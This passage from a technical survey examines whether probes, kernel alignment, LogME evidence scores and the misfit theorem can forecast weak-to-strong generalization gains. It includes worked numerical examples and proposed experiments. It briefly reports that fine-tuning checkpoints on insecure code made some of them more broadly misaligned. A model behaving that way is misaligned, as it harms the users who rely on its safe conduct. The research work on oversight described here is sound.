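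The later checkpoints, 104 for Pythia and 267 for OLMo, would provide a better test because both curves have levelled off by then and time explains less. They are also closer to the finished models that a forecaster would have to choose between. However, the correlations cover only earlier checkpoints. The team attributes the students' late fluctuations to noise in the weak labels. If that is right, there is little reason to expect a probe fitted on true labels to predict those fluctuations.

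Another way to avoid the confounder is to hold the model fixed and vary the task. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) measures how linearly a pretrained model represents each of a set of factual relations, which link subjects to answers, and how well the model generalizes on that relation after fine-tuning. The two measures had a correlation between 0.87 and 0.92 within each of 11 models, and no 95% confidence interval went below 0.72. The correlation remained after controlling for how well the pretrained model already recalled the facts. When a fine-tuned model failed to generalize, its wrong answers tended to match the probe's.

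Training time can't explain a difference between two relations in the same model, so such a difference is stronger evidence that a frozen representation can forecast fine-tuning results. But the study doesn't involve a weak supervisor, so it doesn't show whether the relationship holds when the labels contain systematic errors.

### What the theories require of pretrained features

Yao and colleagues also offer a theory of why pretraining should matter. Their strong model is a single artificial neuron that predicts $f(w^\top x)$, where $w$ is a weight vector of length one. The true answer is $f(v_*^\top x)$, so learning the task means turning $w$ toward $v_*$. The inputs vary most along a direction $v$. Pretraining finds $v$ from unlabelled data by principal component analysis and uses it as the starting point for $w$. Pretraining therefore helps if $v$ is close to $v_*$.

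Without pretraining, $w$ starts in a random direction in $d$ dimensions, so its overlap with $v_*$ is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.01 when $d$ is 10,000. For the difficult tasks that the theory assumes, training cannot increase such a small overlap much if the number of examples is only proportional to $d$. The model then stays near its random start even with true labels, so the strong ceiling is worse than the weak supervisor.

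If $w$ starts close enough to $v_*$, the gradient computed from weak labels still points in a useful direction:

$$\langle \nabla L_{\text{weak}}(w),\, w - v_* \rangle \ \ge\ \mu \lVert w - v_* \rVert^2 - \phi \lVert w - v_* \rVert$$

Here $\mu$ measures how strongly the true task pulls $w$ toward $v_*$, and $\phi$ bounds how much the supervisor's errors can distort the gradient. While the distance from $w$ to $v_*$ exceeds $\phi/\mu$, the right-hand side is positive and each step on average brings the student closer to $v_*$. Within that distance, the supervisor's errors can cancel the pull, so the student stops improving. This reproduces the shape of the checkpoint curves, which show failure, then a rise, then a plateau.

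The theory also limits what a forecast could achieve. The student's eventual error bound depends on the learning rate, the task and the supervisor's bias, but not on how well the pretrained direction matched the task, as long as it was close enough. A measurement of the starting direction would therefore forecast whether the student gets past the threshold, but would be much less useful for predicting which of two mature checkpoints is better. The bound alone doesn't guarantee a gain, because the supervisor must also be farther from the truth than the point where the student stops.

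For three example activation functions, the proof guarantees the result only if $w$ starts within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of $v_*$, but in simulations the useful region extended to about 50 degrees. Students that started out worse than their supervisor still overtook it at well-chosen learning rates, while at rates above roughly 0.01 every student failed, including those with excellent starting points. A forecast based only on the pretrained model would miss both of these learning-rate effects.

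Awano and Suzuki's theory assumes less about what pretraining learns than Yao and colleagues' theory does. In Awano and Suzuki's theory, pretraining finds only a subspace that contains the task's direction, and training on the weak labels has to find the direction within it. In Yao and colleagues' theory, pretraining has already found approximately the right direction, up to its sign, and training on the weak labels first determines the sign and then refines the direction.

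In Awano and Suzuki's model, the student generates its own training inputs, nearly all of which lie in the relevant subspace, and the supervisor scores them. The algorithm then applies a nonlinear transformation to the scores, so that each update multiplies a neuron's overlap with the target by a roughly constant factor greater than one. Even a small initial overlap therefore grows quickly. Under ordinary training on true scores, the growth depends on a higher power of the overlap, so a small overlap barely grows.

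In Awano and Suzuki's simulation, with 1,024 input dimensions and a 128-dimensional subspace, the target neurons that started with enough overlap and had suitable signs reached an overlap of about 0.95 within 10,000 steps. Neurons that represented a second, related task kept theirs at about 1.0. Awano and Suzuki also trained the same network on the true scores of inputs spread over the whole space. After 20 million steps, the target neurons had not yet converged, and the second task's neurons had drifted to an overlap of about 0.8 with the target direction, losing what they had represented before. The inputs and the transformation also differed between the two runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weak versus true labels. It still shows how much the outcome can depend on the student's training inputs, a dependence that a probe fitted to a fixed dataset doesn't measure.

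One of the two theories suggests measuring whether the main direction of variation in the representation matches the task, and the other suggests measuring whether the task lies in a small subspace that the model has already separated out. Last-layer probe accuracy does not quite measure either, because a probe can use any combination of thousands of coordinates, including directions that account for almost none of the variation.

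### What high probe accuracy can mean

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that if a model turns its inputs into enough sufficiently varied features, a linear probe can read almost any smooth quantity from them, even if the model's weights are random. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't establish that a model has learned to organize its representation around the probed concept, because the model may only have produced a very large collection of features.

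In an experiment with a small network whose inputs depend on two hidden numbers, a probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly from a randomly initialized copy with about 100 or more features. To distinguish trained networks from random ones, the researchers reversed the probe and measured how much of the representation's variation could be predicted from the hidden numbers. This was nearly all of it for a network trained with a penalty on large weights, but only about a fifth for the random one. Without the penalty, a trained network with 1,024 features scored 0.78 in reverse, although its ordinary probe was practically perfect.

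This reverse measure is closer than a probe to the condition in Yao and colleagues' theory, where the direction of greatest variation has to match the task. Across three sizes of DINOv3, a family of image models, probe R² rose from 0.855 in the smallest to 0.914 in the largest, while reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169. If weak-to-strong gains depend on the dominant directions, a probe could rank these models in reverse order. No one has run a weak-to-strong experiment on them.

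The random-feature argument has limits at realistic sizes. On images of simple scenes, a probe on the 768 features of a pretrained DINOv3 model recovered object positions with an R² of 0.88, compared with 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. Tuning the probe's penalty raised the random network's R² to 0.66, so part of the gap came from how the researchers had fitted the probe, but pretraining still made a clear difference. Kutluozen and colleagues tested only vision models, and their variance-based measures can underrate concepts that a model encodes faithfully in low-variance directions.

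Random features can't explain the rise in Pythia's probe accuracy during early pretraining, because the first checkpoint is a randomly initialized network and serves as a baseline. They could explain part of the accuracy at any single checkpoint, which makes it hard to compare absolute scores across models with different numbers of features.

Other studies use stricter baselines. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares probes on a pretrained language model with probes on 100 randomly reinitialized copies. In one experiment, only the middle layers reliably outperformed the random copies, so a forecast that uses only the last layer may be unreliable. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) follows probes across pretraining and, for one task, requires them to score at least 10 percentage points higher than a classifier that uses only weighted word counts.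 Preference data may need a similar check, since a few stock refusal phrases could be enough to identify harmless replies.

### Generalization among mature checkpoints

Mature checkpoints can differ a great deal, even though student accuracy plateaus. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* tests OLMo3 checkpoints on prompts where copying a superficial pattern gives the wrong answer. On one arithmetic test, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on common benchmarks stayed stable. The effects of fine-tuning also jumped between checkpoints. Training on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave more broadly, left some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer.

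The researchers used their prompts to pick one checkpoint that generalized well, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that generalized poorly, at 4.9 trillion. After the same fine-tuning on mathematics, the first scored 36.3% on graduate-level science questions and the second 29.8%. Measurements taken before fine-tuning can therefore forecast something about its results even among mature checkpoints, though here the measurements were of behaviour and the fine-tuning used ordinary labels.

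Measures computed from activations or gradients without a probe, which the researchers tested in an appendix, did worse. One of them, RankMe, uses the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix to estimate how many directions the representations effectively use. For each measure and dataset, the researchers calculated the correlation with generalization at every layer and kept the strongest positive and strongest negative values. Average correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.56 in absolute value. A random baseline reached 0.4 under the same procedure, because the best of many layers will usually correlate fairly well by chance.

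The correlations behind these averages also differed widely between datasets. For RankMe on activations, the best positive correlation was 0.87 on one dataset and 0.15 on another. For a related measure on gradients, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.95. The same measure could correlate positively at one layer and negatively at another, and checkpoints that generalized well could have either a high or a low activation rank. Anyone using such a measure would need to know in advance which layer to use and whether a high value predicts better generalization, and both seem to depend on the dataset.

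These measures don't use labels, and they were tested on predicting how models respond to prompts, so their failure isn't direct evidence against a probe fitted to true answers for a specific concept. But how well a probe predicts may also vary between tasks. OLMo's probe ranked the early checkpoints better on HH-RLHF than on CAI-Harmless, with Spearman correlations of 0.66 and 0.39, even though the two preference tasks are fairly similar.

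## Evidence scores and kernel alignment with the true labels

Kernel alignment and the evidence score each compare the model's frozen representations of a set of inputs with their true labels and give a single number. Unlike a probe fitted on true labels, neither forecast needs a test set, which helps when trusted answers are scarce. Both also reflect how prominent the concept is among everything else the model represents, which a probe's accuracy doesn't show.

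Evidence scores and kernel alignment come from ordinary supervised learning, where researchers use them to choose a kernel or a pretrained model without training every candidate. Neither formula uses the weak supervisor's labels, so two students can have identical scores and very different gains.

### Kernel alignment

Write the true labels of $n$ inputs as a vector $y$ of +1s and −1s. The matrix $yy^\top$ then has +1 wherever two inputs share a label and −1 wherever they don't. A representation with this kernel matrix would separate the two classes and encode nothing else. Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues, in *On Kernel-Target Alignment*, measure how close a kernel matrix $K$ comes to this ideal:

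$$A(K,y) = \frac{\langle K,\, yy^\top\rangle_F}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert yy^\top\rVert_F} = \frac{y^\top K y}{n\,\lVert K\rVert_F}$$

The numerator multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the products, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is a cosine, which equals 1 for a perfect match. For the three inputs used earlier to introduce the kernel matrix, with representations (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), the labels (1, −1, −1) give an alignment of 0.54 and the labels (1, 1, −1) give 0.30. The first alignment is higher because those labels put the second and third inputs, the pair with the largest inner product, in the same class.

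It helps to split $K$ into its eigenvectors $v_i$, which are independent patterns of variation across the inputs, and their eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which measure how strong each pattern is:

$$A(K,y) = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i^\top y)^2}{n\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}$$

Alignment is high if the labels lie along the representation's strongest directions, which is close to what Yao and colleagues' theory requires of pretraining. But the denominator includes every direction, even those unrelated to the task. If a representation has $k$ equally strong directions and one of them matches the labels exactly, the alignment is $1/\sqrt{k}$. With 100 such directions it is only 0.1, although a probe could predict the labels perfectly. A general-purpose language model encodes far more than one task, so low alignment doesn't necessarily mean a low ceiling.

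Another flaw in the original formula is that the score can depend on the class ratio. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) demonstrates this with an example of two classes, each at its own point. The alignment is 0.71 when the classes are equally common and approaches 1 as one becomes more common, although the problem is equally easy throughout. The paper fixes this by subtracting the average representation from every input's representation before computing $K$, which makes the alignment in the example 1 whatever the class ratio.

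Centring also matters in practice. On each of five datasets, Cortes and colleagues correlated the alignment of various kernels with how well those kernels performed. Centred alignment gave correlations of 0.94 or higher on all five datasets. The original version gave 0.86 or higher on four, but −0.45 on the fifth, Splice. These results are a good reason to centre a language model's activations before computing alignment from them.

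Kernel alignment needs no test set because computing it doesn't involve fitting anything to the labels. Cristianini and colleagues prove that the alignment measured on a random sample stays close to its expected value, with a deviation that shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size. They also offered a proof that high alignment guarantees a good simple classifier, but Cortes and colleagues call that proof erroneous and prove their own version for centred alignment. The corrected result shows only that a good predictor exists for the kernel, and fine-tuning may not find it.

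The protection against overfitting disappears once someone tunes the representation to raise the score. Cristianini and colleagues reweighted a kernel's eigenvectors to increase its alignment with the labels on part of a breast cancer dataset. With 20% of the data labelled, alignment rose from 0.072 to 0.273 on the labelled part and fell from 0.081 to 0.034 on the rest. With half or more labelled, it rose on both. Someone who tries dozens of layers on a small trusted sample and keeps the best-aligned one faces a milder form of the same risk.

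### The evidence score

The evidence score starts from a linear model, as a probe does, but averages over all possible weights instead of choosing the best ones. The model assumes that each weight comes from a Gaussian distribution with variance $1/\alpha$, and that each label equals the weighted sum of the input's features plus Gaussian noise with variance $1/\beta$. With $F$ for the matrix of features, the evidence is the probability of the observed labels after averaging over the weights $w$:

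$$p(y \mid F,\alpha,\beta) = \int p(w\mid\alpha)\; p(y\mid F,w,\beta)\; dw$$

You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, take the logarithm, maximize it over $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and divide by the number of examples. The integral has an exact solution, which one can write in terms of the kernel matrix $K = FF^\top$:

$$\text{LogME} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\alpha,\beta}\left[-\tfrac12\, y^\top C^{-1}y - \tfrac12\log|C| - \tfrac n2\log 2\pi\right],\qquad C = \tfrac1\alpha K + \tfrac1\beta I$$

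Under the model, the labels have covariance $C$, with variance $\lambda_i/\alpha + 1/\beta$ along eigenvector $v_i$. The first term of the score lowers it when the labels vary along directions where the model predicts little variation. The second term lowers it when the model predicts large variation along many directions, because the model then spreads its probability over many labellings that did not occur. So a representation scores well when the labels lie mostly along a few eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Like alignment, the evidence depends only on the eigenvalues and on how much of the labels lies along each eigenvector.

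With more features than examples, a probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, so its fit to the training data is uninformative. The evidence for random labels stays low even then, because very few settings of the weights produce them. Another way to see why it needs no test set is to write the evidence as a product:

$$p(y) = p(y_1)\,p(y_2\mid y_1)\,p(y_3\mid y_1,y_2)\cdots$$

Each factor is the probability of one label given only the labels before it, so every label serves once as a small test.

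Because the evidence is a product, its first few factors, where the model has seen almost no labels, count as much as the last ones. A representation that gives poor predictions at first but improves quickly can therefore score lower than one that starts well and stops improving. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, 2022) shows that evidence can even correlate negatively with generalization. As a partial remedy, it suggests a conditional version that scores some of the labels after conditioning on the others, which tracks generalization better.

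LogME also treats a yes/no answer as a number with Gaussian noise. *PACTran* (2022), a paper on a rival family of scores, describes this as a theoretical weakness but acknowledges that averaging over weights makes LogME less prone to overfitting than a directly fitted least-squares model.

The main attraction is speed. For one language model on MNLI, a benchmark of whether one sentence implies another, You et al. needed 1,157 seconds to compute LogME, including 1,130 to extract the features. Fine-tuning with a proper search over training settings took 100,200 seconds.

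### How well the scores predict ordinary fine-tuning

We can ask how well such scores forecast the strong ceiling, which is an ordinary fine-tuning result, before asking whether they forecast a weak-to-strong result. You et al. compared LogME with fine-tuned accuracy for ten image models on nine datasets. They used a weighted form of Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that the score orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. The value was 0.7 or 0.8 on most datasets and about 0.5 on the worst. For eight language models on seven tasks, LogME ordered the models perfectly on three tasks, though some of the seven rankings covered fewer than eight models because published results were missing.

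Later comparisons are less consistent. *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (2025) reports a τ of about 0.83 for LogME on two surgical video datasets, while another score, TransRate, ranked the models in roughly the wrong order. The τ for LogME dropped to between 0.70 and 0.75 when the researchers summarized each video by its maximum score instead of its mean. In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) ran 715,000 variations of such comparisons and found that small changes to the setup alter which score performs best. LogME was best for choosing what data to pretrain an image-segmentation model on, but another score was best for choosing an architecture for image classification.

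The evidence is worse for small samples, which are probably what an overseer with a few trusted answers would have. Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, tested seven scores, including LogME, on eight medical datasets, each with twelve pretrained candidates. Even when the scores used all of the training data, their rankings agreed poorly with the fine-tuned ranking. The team then drew five random 5% samples, of about 27 images each, from a breast ultrasound dataset. LogME ranked the model pretrained on blood cells first on four of the samples and last on the fifth.

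Some of the disagreement comes from the fine-tuned results. The same blood-cell model came third, sixth or tenth depending on which images Claßen and colleagues used for fine-tuning. On one of the larger datasets, every candidate reached an AUROC of at least 0.99, so their order meant little. A score can't reliably rank candidates that are nearly tied, as large pretrained models may be on easy tasks.

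These scores also use the model's features from before fine-tuning, which changes them, and You and colleagues leave that change to future work. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, show how much it can matter. They pretrained 278 small models, differing only in their random seeds, on synthetic statements about the positions of cities, and then fine-tuned each one on a new geometric task. Each fine-tuning example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the generalization test mixed the two groups.

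The models' accuracy on mixed examples ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. On new examples of the kind they had trained on, the median model scored 0.89, and models that never generalized did as well as those that did. A linear probe fitted before any fine-tuning partly predicted which models would generalize. The top tenth of models by probe score contained 7 of the 15 that later generalized best, whereas a random tenth would contain one or two. Yang and Park find that models with poor representations fit the task by changing those representations.

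When Yang and Park added a penalty for changing the representation during fine-tuning, accuracy on familiar examples spread out between 0.10 and 0.86 and correlated with generalization at 0.67. A score computed from frozen features should therefore work best for a student that stays close to its pretrained representation, and may badly underestimate the ceiling for one whose representation can change freely. Yang and Park used correct labels for all fine-tuning.

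### Two students with the same scores and different gains

Even a perfect forecast of the ceiling would leave the gain open. The following example is invented and small enough to check by hand. A task consists of four inputs, and three patterns across them are

$$u_1 = (1,1,-1,-1),\quad u_2 = (1,-1,1,-1),\quad u_3 = (1,-1,-1,1).$$

The true labels are $u_1$. The weak supervisor predicts $0.6\,u_1 + 0.49\,u_2$, which is the right pattern at reduced strength plus a wrong one. Its mean squared error is $0.4^2 + 0.49^2$, or about 0.40. Student A has two features, whose values on the four inputs are $u_1$ and $u_2$. Student B has the features $u_1$ and $u_3$. Each student fits a linear layer to the supervisor's predictions by least squares.

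| | Student A | Student B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment with true labels | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Log evidence per label, with both variances at 1 | −1.42 | −1.42 |
| Error of the strong ceiling | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction after weak training | $0.6\,u_1 + 0.49\,u_2$ | $0.6\,u_1$ |
| Error after weak training | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Gain | 0 | 0.24 |
| Share of the gap recovered | 0% | 60% |

A can express the supervisor's mistake and copies it exactly. B has no feature that resembles the mistake, so least squares drops it. Yet no score based on the features and the true labels can tell the two students apart. If one swaps the third and fourth inputs, which have the same label, $u_1$ stays the same and $u_2$ becomes $u_3$, so student A turns into student B. Alignment, evidence, probe accuracy and anything else that ignores the order of the inputs must give both the same value. (The maximized evidence is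 infinite for both, because their features fit the labels exactly and the noise variance can shrink to zero. The table therefore fixes the variances.)

The supervisor's predictions all have the right sign here, so a test of yes/no accuracy would show no errors to correct. Raising 0.49 to 0.7 makes the supervisor wrong on the second and third inputs. Student A then has 50% accuracy and student B has 100%, but their scores against the true labels are still identical.

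With the weak labels in place of the true ones, the alignment differs between the students but ranks them in the wrong order. It is 0.71 for A, which gains nothing, and 0.42 for B. Choosing the student with the lowest alignment wouldn't work either, because a student whose features had nothing in common with $u_1$ or $u_2$ would have an alignment of zero and learn nothing.

The general rule for linear students has the same form. Let $g$ be the weak labels, and let $P$ be the operation that keeps the part of a label vector that the student's features can express and removes the rest. A student trained on $g$ by least squares predicts $Pg$. With $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ for the mean of the squared entries over the training inputs, its error and gain are

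$$\text{error} = \lVert y - Py\rVert^2 + \lVert P(g-y)\rVert^2$$

$$\text{gain} = \lVert (g-y) - P(g-y)\rVert^2 - \lVert y - Py\rVert^2$$

The term $\lVert y - Py\rVert^2$ is the error of the strong ceiling. The gain is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can't express, minus the ceiling's error. Alignment and evidence scores computed with the true labels can estimate only the ceiling's error, since the supervisor term depends on $g$. *On Kernel Eigen-alignments of KRR* (2026) makes the related point that in kernel regression generally, the generalization error can depend strongly on the labels the learner has to fit, even when the kernel matrix is fixed.

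### When true-label scores can still rank students or tasks

The formulas also suggest that a true-label score could be used most safely to forecast a student's final error when the candidates' ceilings differ widely, for example among the early pretraining checkpoints of one model. More of the variation in final error then comes from the ceiling's error than from differences in how much of the supervisor's error each student copies.

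Forecasting the gain requires the stronger condition that the students share a supervisor and are unable to copy similar amounts of its error. Suppose the supervisor's error is 0.40 and each of three students fails to express 0.24 of it. If their ceilings have errors of 0, 0.10 and 0.20, their gains are 0.24, 0.14 and 0.04, and their PGRs, in terms of error, are 60%, 47% and 20%. A score that ranks the ceilings correctly therefore also ranks the gains and PGRs correctly. If all three ceilings are near-perfect, however, the score can't use them to distinguish the students, and the gains depend only on how much of the supervisor's error each student copies.

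Alignment could have an advantage over a probe if the supervisor's errors are close to random. Random errors spread evenly over all directions, so on $n$ inputs, a student whose features span $k$ directions copies an average fraction $k/n$ of them. With 1,000 inputs, a student with 100 equally strong directions would copy 10% of the errors, and one with 400 would copy 40%. If one of those directions matches the true labels, both students have perfect ceilings, but their alignments are 0.10 and 0.05, which correctly ranks the first student higher. This argument may not hold for real supervisors, whose errors are at least partly systematic. In Burns and colleagues' experiments with artificial label sets, students learned systematic errors much faster than random ones.

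Comparisons between tasks are riskier, because each task brings its own supervisor errors. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* includes results for the same three tasks under two weak supervisors, with students trained using the confidence loss:

| Task | PGR with GPT-2 as supervisor | PGR with Qwen-1.8B as supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SciQ | 60.98% | 59.38% |
| CosmosQA | 27.49% | 20.87% |
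| BoolQ | −10.76% | 32.85% |

For any one student, a score based on its features and the true labels ranks the three tasks the same way whichever supervisor is used. CosmosQA and BoolQ swap places when the supervisor changes, so the score's ranking can match at most one of the two columns. This is weak evidence, since there are only three tasks and PGR is noisy. Still, SciQ leads by a wide margin under both supervisors, as one would expect if only large differences between tasks survive a change of supervisor.

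### An experiment that would test the scores against PGR

No published study seems to have compared LogME, kernel alignment or a close relative with PGR or with the gain. The closest work on language models is *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It uses sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a small number of active features, to forecast how supervised fine-tuning will change performance in other domains. The forecasts correlate with the actual changes at above 0.7. A change in performance is closer to the gain than final accuracy is, but the forecasts don't account for a supervisor's errors.

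*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* paired four weak models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three strong ones of 7 to 9 billion on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks, for 180 combinations. It measured how similar each pair was before weak-to-strong training and compared this with the gain afterwards. The same runs could test whether LogME and centred alignment predict the gain, with both computed from a trusted sample of true labels at a layer fixed in advance. Given Claßen and colleagues' results, it would make sense to repeat the test with several sample sizes and several random draws.

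The design needs more strong models, though, because with three students per supervisor and task, a score with no predictive value would rank them correctly by chance one time in six. Xue and colleagues used 52 language models to test their label-free measure, so a larger pool is feasible. The analysis should first check whether the scores predict the strong ceiling, and then whether they predict the gain better than probe accuracy and the other simple baselines do.

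The most informative addition would be pairs of supervisors with equal accuracy but different errors, for example from different model families. A true-label score can't tell such supervisors apart. If the resulting differences in gains made up 40% of the total variation, no true-label score could explain more than 60%, however well it measured the representation. The trusted sample would also show which answers the supervisor gets wrong, so the researchers could estimate how much of that error each student's features can express. With a penalty on large weights, a student with thousands of features wouldn't appear able to express everything.

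## The theorem that ties the gain to the misfit

A linear student's gain is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can't express, minus the error of the strong ceiling. Estimating either quantity directly requires true labels. But if the ceiling's error is zero, the weak labels and the student's predictions are enough to calculate the gain. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, proves this and gives a slightly weaker guarantee for a wider class of students.

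The theorem uses the misfit, which is the trained student's mean squared error against the weak labels. A large misfit is a good sign even though training is meant to reduce it. The intuition is that a strong student can express the right answers but not all of its supervisor's mistakes, so any disagreement left after training consists of mistakes the student failed to copy.

### Statement and proof

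Let $y$ be the true answer as a function of the input, $g$ the supervisor's prediction and $s$ the student's. The student keeps its representation fixed and trains only a head on top of it. Let $V$ be the set of all functions it can reach this way. The theorem has four assumptions:

1. The loss is squared error, averaged over the data distribution.
2. $V$ is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Linear heads satisfy this.
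3. $y$ is in $V$, so the strong ceiling is perfect. This is realizability.
4. $s$ is the member of $V$ closest to $g$ on the whole data distribution, not just on a training sample.

Then the student's error is at most the weak error minus the misfit:

$$\mathbb{E}[(s-y)^2] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[(g-y)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(s-g)^2]$$

The supervisor can be any function at all. Its architecture, its representation and the way it learned the task play no role.

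The proof starts by expanding the weak error around the student's prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}[(g-y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(s-y)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(s-g)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(y-s)(s-g)]$$

The theorem follows if the last term is not negative. To check this, take a small step from $s$ toward the truth, to $w = s + t(y-s)$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. Both $s$ and $y$ are in $V$, so $w$ is too, by convexity. No member of $V$ is closer to $g$ than $s$ is, hence

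$$0 \le \mathbb{E}[(w-g)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(s-g)^2] = 2t\,\mathbb{E}[(y-s)(s-g)] + t^2\,\mathbb{E}[(y-s)^2]$$

Dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ go to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[(y-s)(s-g)] \ge 0$, which completes the proof. Geometrically, $s$ is the projection of $g$ onto $V$, and the triangle with vertices $g$, $s$ and $y$ has an angle of at least 90 degrees at $s$.

With a linear head, $V$ also contains the points on the far side of $s$, so $t$ can be negative. The cross term then has to be zero, and the gain equals the misfit. Most of the experiments use linear heads and find a gain close to the misfit, consistent with this equality, although the theorem only guarantees a gain at least that large.

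An example shows why convexity matters. Suppose a student can only answer 0 or 1 to every question, the truth is always 1, and the supervisor always predicts 0.4. The student picks 0, because 0.4 is closer to 0 than to 1. The weak error is 0.36 and the misfit is 0.16, so the formula would give a student error of at most 0.20, but the actual error is 1.

### Computing the misfit before fine-tuning

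Measuring the misfit requires a trained student, weak labels and fresh inputs, but no true labels. With frozen features and a linear head, training is a single regression, and the misfit is the mean square of $g - Pg$, the part of the weak labels that the student's features can't express. A researcher can calculate this before fine-tuning the whole network and use it to forecast the result.

The misfit has to be measured on fresh inputs because the theorem applies to the whole data distribution. A student with more features than examples can fit its training labels perfectly, so its misfit on the training inputs can be zero even when it beats its supervisor.

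Realizability makes it possible to calculate the gain without true labels. The general formula for the gain contains a term, $\mathbb{E}[y(g-s)]$, that unlabelled data can't determine. For a linear student, $g-s$ is orthogonal to everything in $V$, so if $y$ is in $V$, this term is zero and only the misfit remains. Li and Cai constructed two cases with identical supervisors and students, and therefore identical misfit, but gains of −1 and +3, so at most one of them can satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

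The four-input example from the section on evidence scores shows the same thing. The truth is $u_1$, and the supervisor predicts $0.6\,u_1 + 0.49\,u_2$. For students A and B, whose features include $u_1$, the misfit equals the gain. A third student, C, has the features $u_2$ and $u_3$ and can't express the truth at all.

| Student | Features | Misfit | Ceiling's error | Student's error | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
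| A | $u_1, u_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B | $u_1, u_3$ | 0.24 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| C | $u_2, u_3$ | 0.36 | 1 | 1.24 | −0.84 |

C has the largest misfit and is by far the worst student. The only part of the weak labels it can learn is the mistake, $0.49\,u_2$, and its misfit consists entirely of the correct part, $0.6\,u_1$. Someone choosing among these three students by misfit alone would pick C. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) restates the theorem's consequence as a larger misfit meaning a larger improvement. That is right under the theorem's assumptions but can be badly wrong without them.

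Too little training also inflates the misfit, even if the student could express the truth. Suppose a heavy penalty on large weights makes student B predict $0.3\,u_1$ instead of $0.6\,u_1$. Its misfit rises from 0.24 to 0.33, while its gain falls from 0.24 to −0.09. An untrained student that predicts 0 everywhere has a misfit of 0.60 and a gain of −0.60. So the misfit is only meaningful for a student that has fitted the weak labels as well as it can. Language models may not meet this condition, because researchers often train them for a single epoch or stop early on purpose.

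### Imperfect ceilings

Real strong models don't have perfect ceilings. For a linear student, write $c$ for the strong ceiling's prediction and $\varepsilon$ for its error. The exact relationship is then

$$\text{gain} = \text{misfit} - 2\,\mathbb{E}[(g-s)(y-c)]$$

The correction compares the part of the weak labels that the student can't express with the part of the true labels that it can't express. For student C, both parts contain $u_1$, so the correction is 2 × 0.6 × 1 = 1.2, and the gain is 0.36 − 1.2 = −0.84.

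I expect the correction to be positive for most real supervisors. They learned from true labels, so what they learned that the student can't express will usually be partly correct. Losing this knowledge adds to the misfit just as correcting a mistake does, so the misfit should tend to overstate the gain.

The correction can't exceed $2\sqrt{\text{misfit}\times\varepsilon}$ in either direction, so a linear student is guaranteed to beat its supervisor if the misfit is more than four times the ceiling's error. With a misfit of 0.24 and a ceiling error of 0.01, the gain must be between 0.14 and 0.34. With a ceiling error of 0.06, the student is guaranteed only to do no worse than its supervisor. Estimating the ceiling's error takes a trusted sample of true labels, so it makes sense to also fit a probe on true labels and use it alongside the misfit, since the probe would have ruled out student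 C.

Charikar and colleagues cover imperfect ceilings and finite samples in their second theorem, which holds for any convex class of heads with bounded outputs. With $n$ weak labels, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{student error} \le \text{weak error} - \text{misfit} + O(\sqrt{\varepsilon}) + O\!\left(\frac{C}{n}\right)^{1/4} + O\!\left(\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{1/4}$$

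where $C$ measures how complex the class of heads is. The terms with $n$ shrink slowly, since halving them takes 16 times as many weak labels. The $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ term can be large even for a good ceiling. In the proof, it stands for $2\varepsilon + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon\times\text{weak error}} + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon\times a}$, where $a$ is the mean squared difference between the student and the ceiling. With a weak error of 0.40, $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 and $a$ = 0.16, this comes to 0.23. A misfit of 0.24 would then guarantee a gain of only about 0.01, even with unlimited data.

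Charikar and colleagues also created student C's situation in synthetic experiments by swapping the roles of their two models. The better model became the supervisor, so its labels were nearly correct, and the worse model became the student. The misfit then matched the loss in accuracy instead of the gain. The formula for linear students predicts this, because when $g$ is nearly equal to $y$, the correction is about twice the misfit and the gain is about minus the misfit.

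The same reversal happened without any deliberate swap. When the researchers cut the pretraining data from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each to 5 tasks with 250 examples each, the larger network learned a worse representation than the smaller one. It was still the "strong" model by size, but its misfit again corresponded to a loss. This case is more worrying for a forecaster, who could not have detected the reversal from the misfit and the model sizes. The forecaster would have needed true labels or another way to judge the larger model's representation.

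### Experiments on regression tasks

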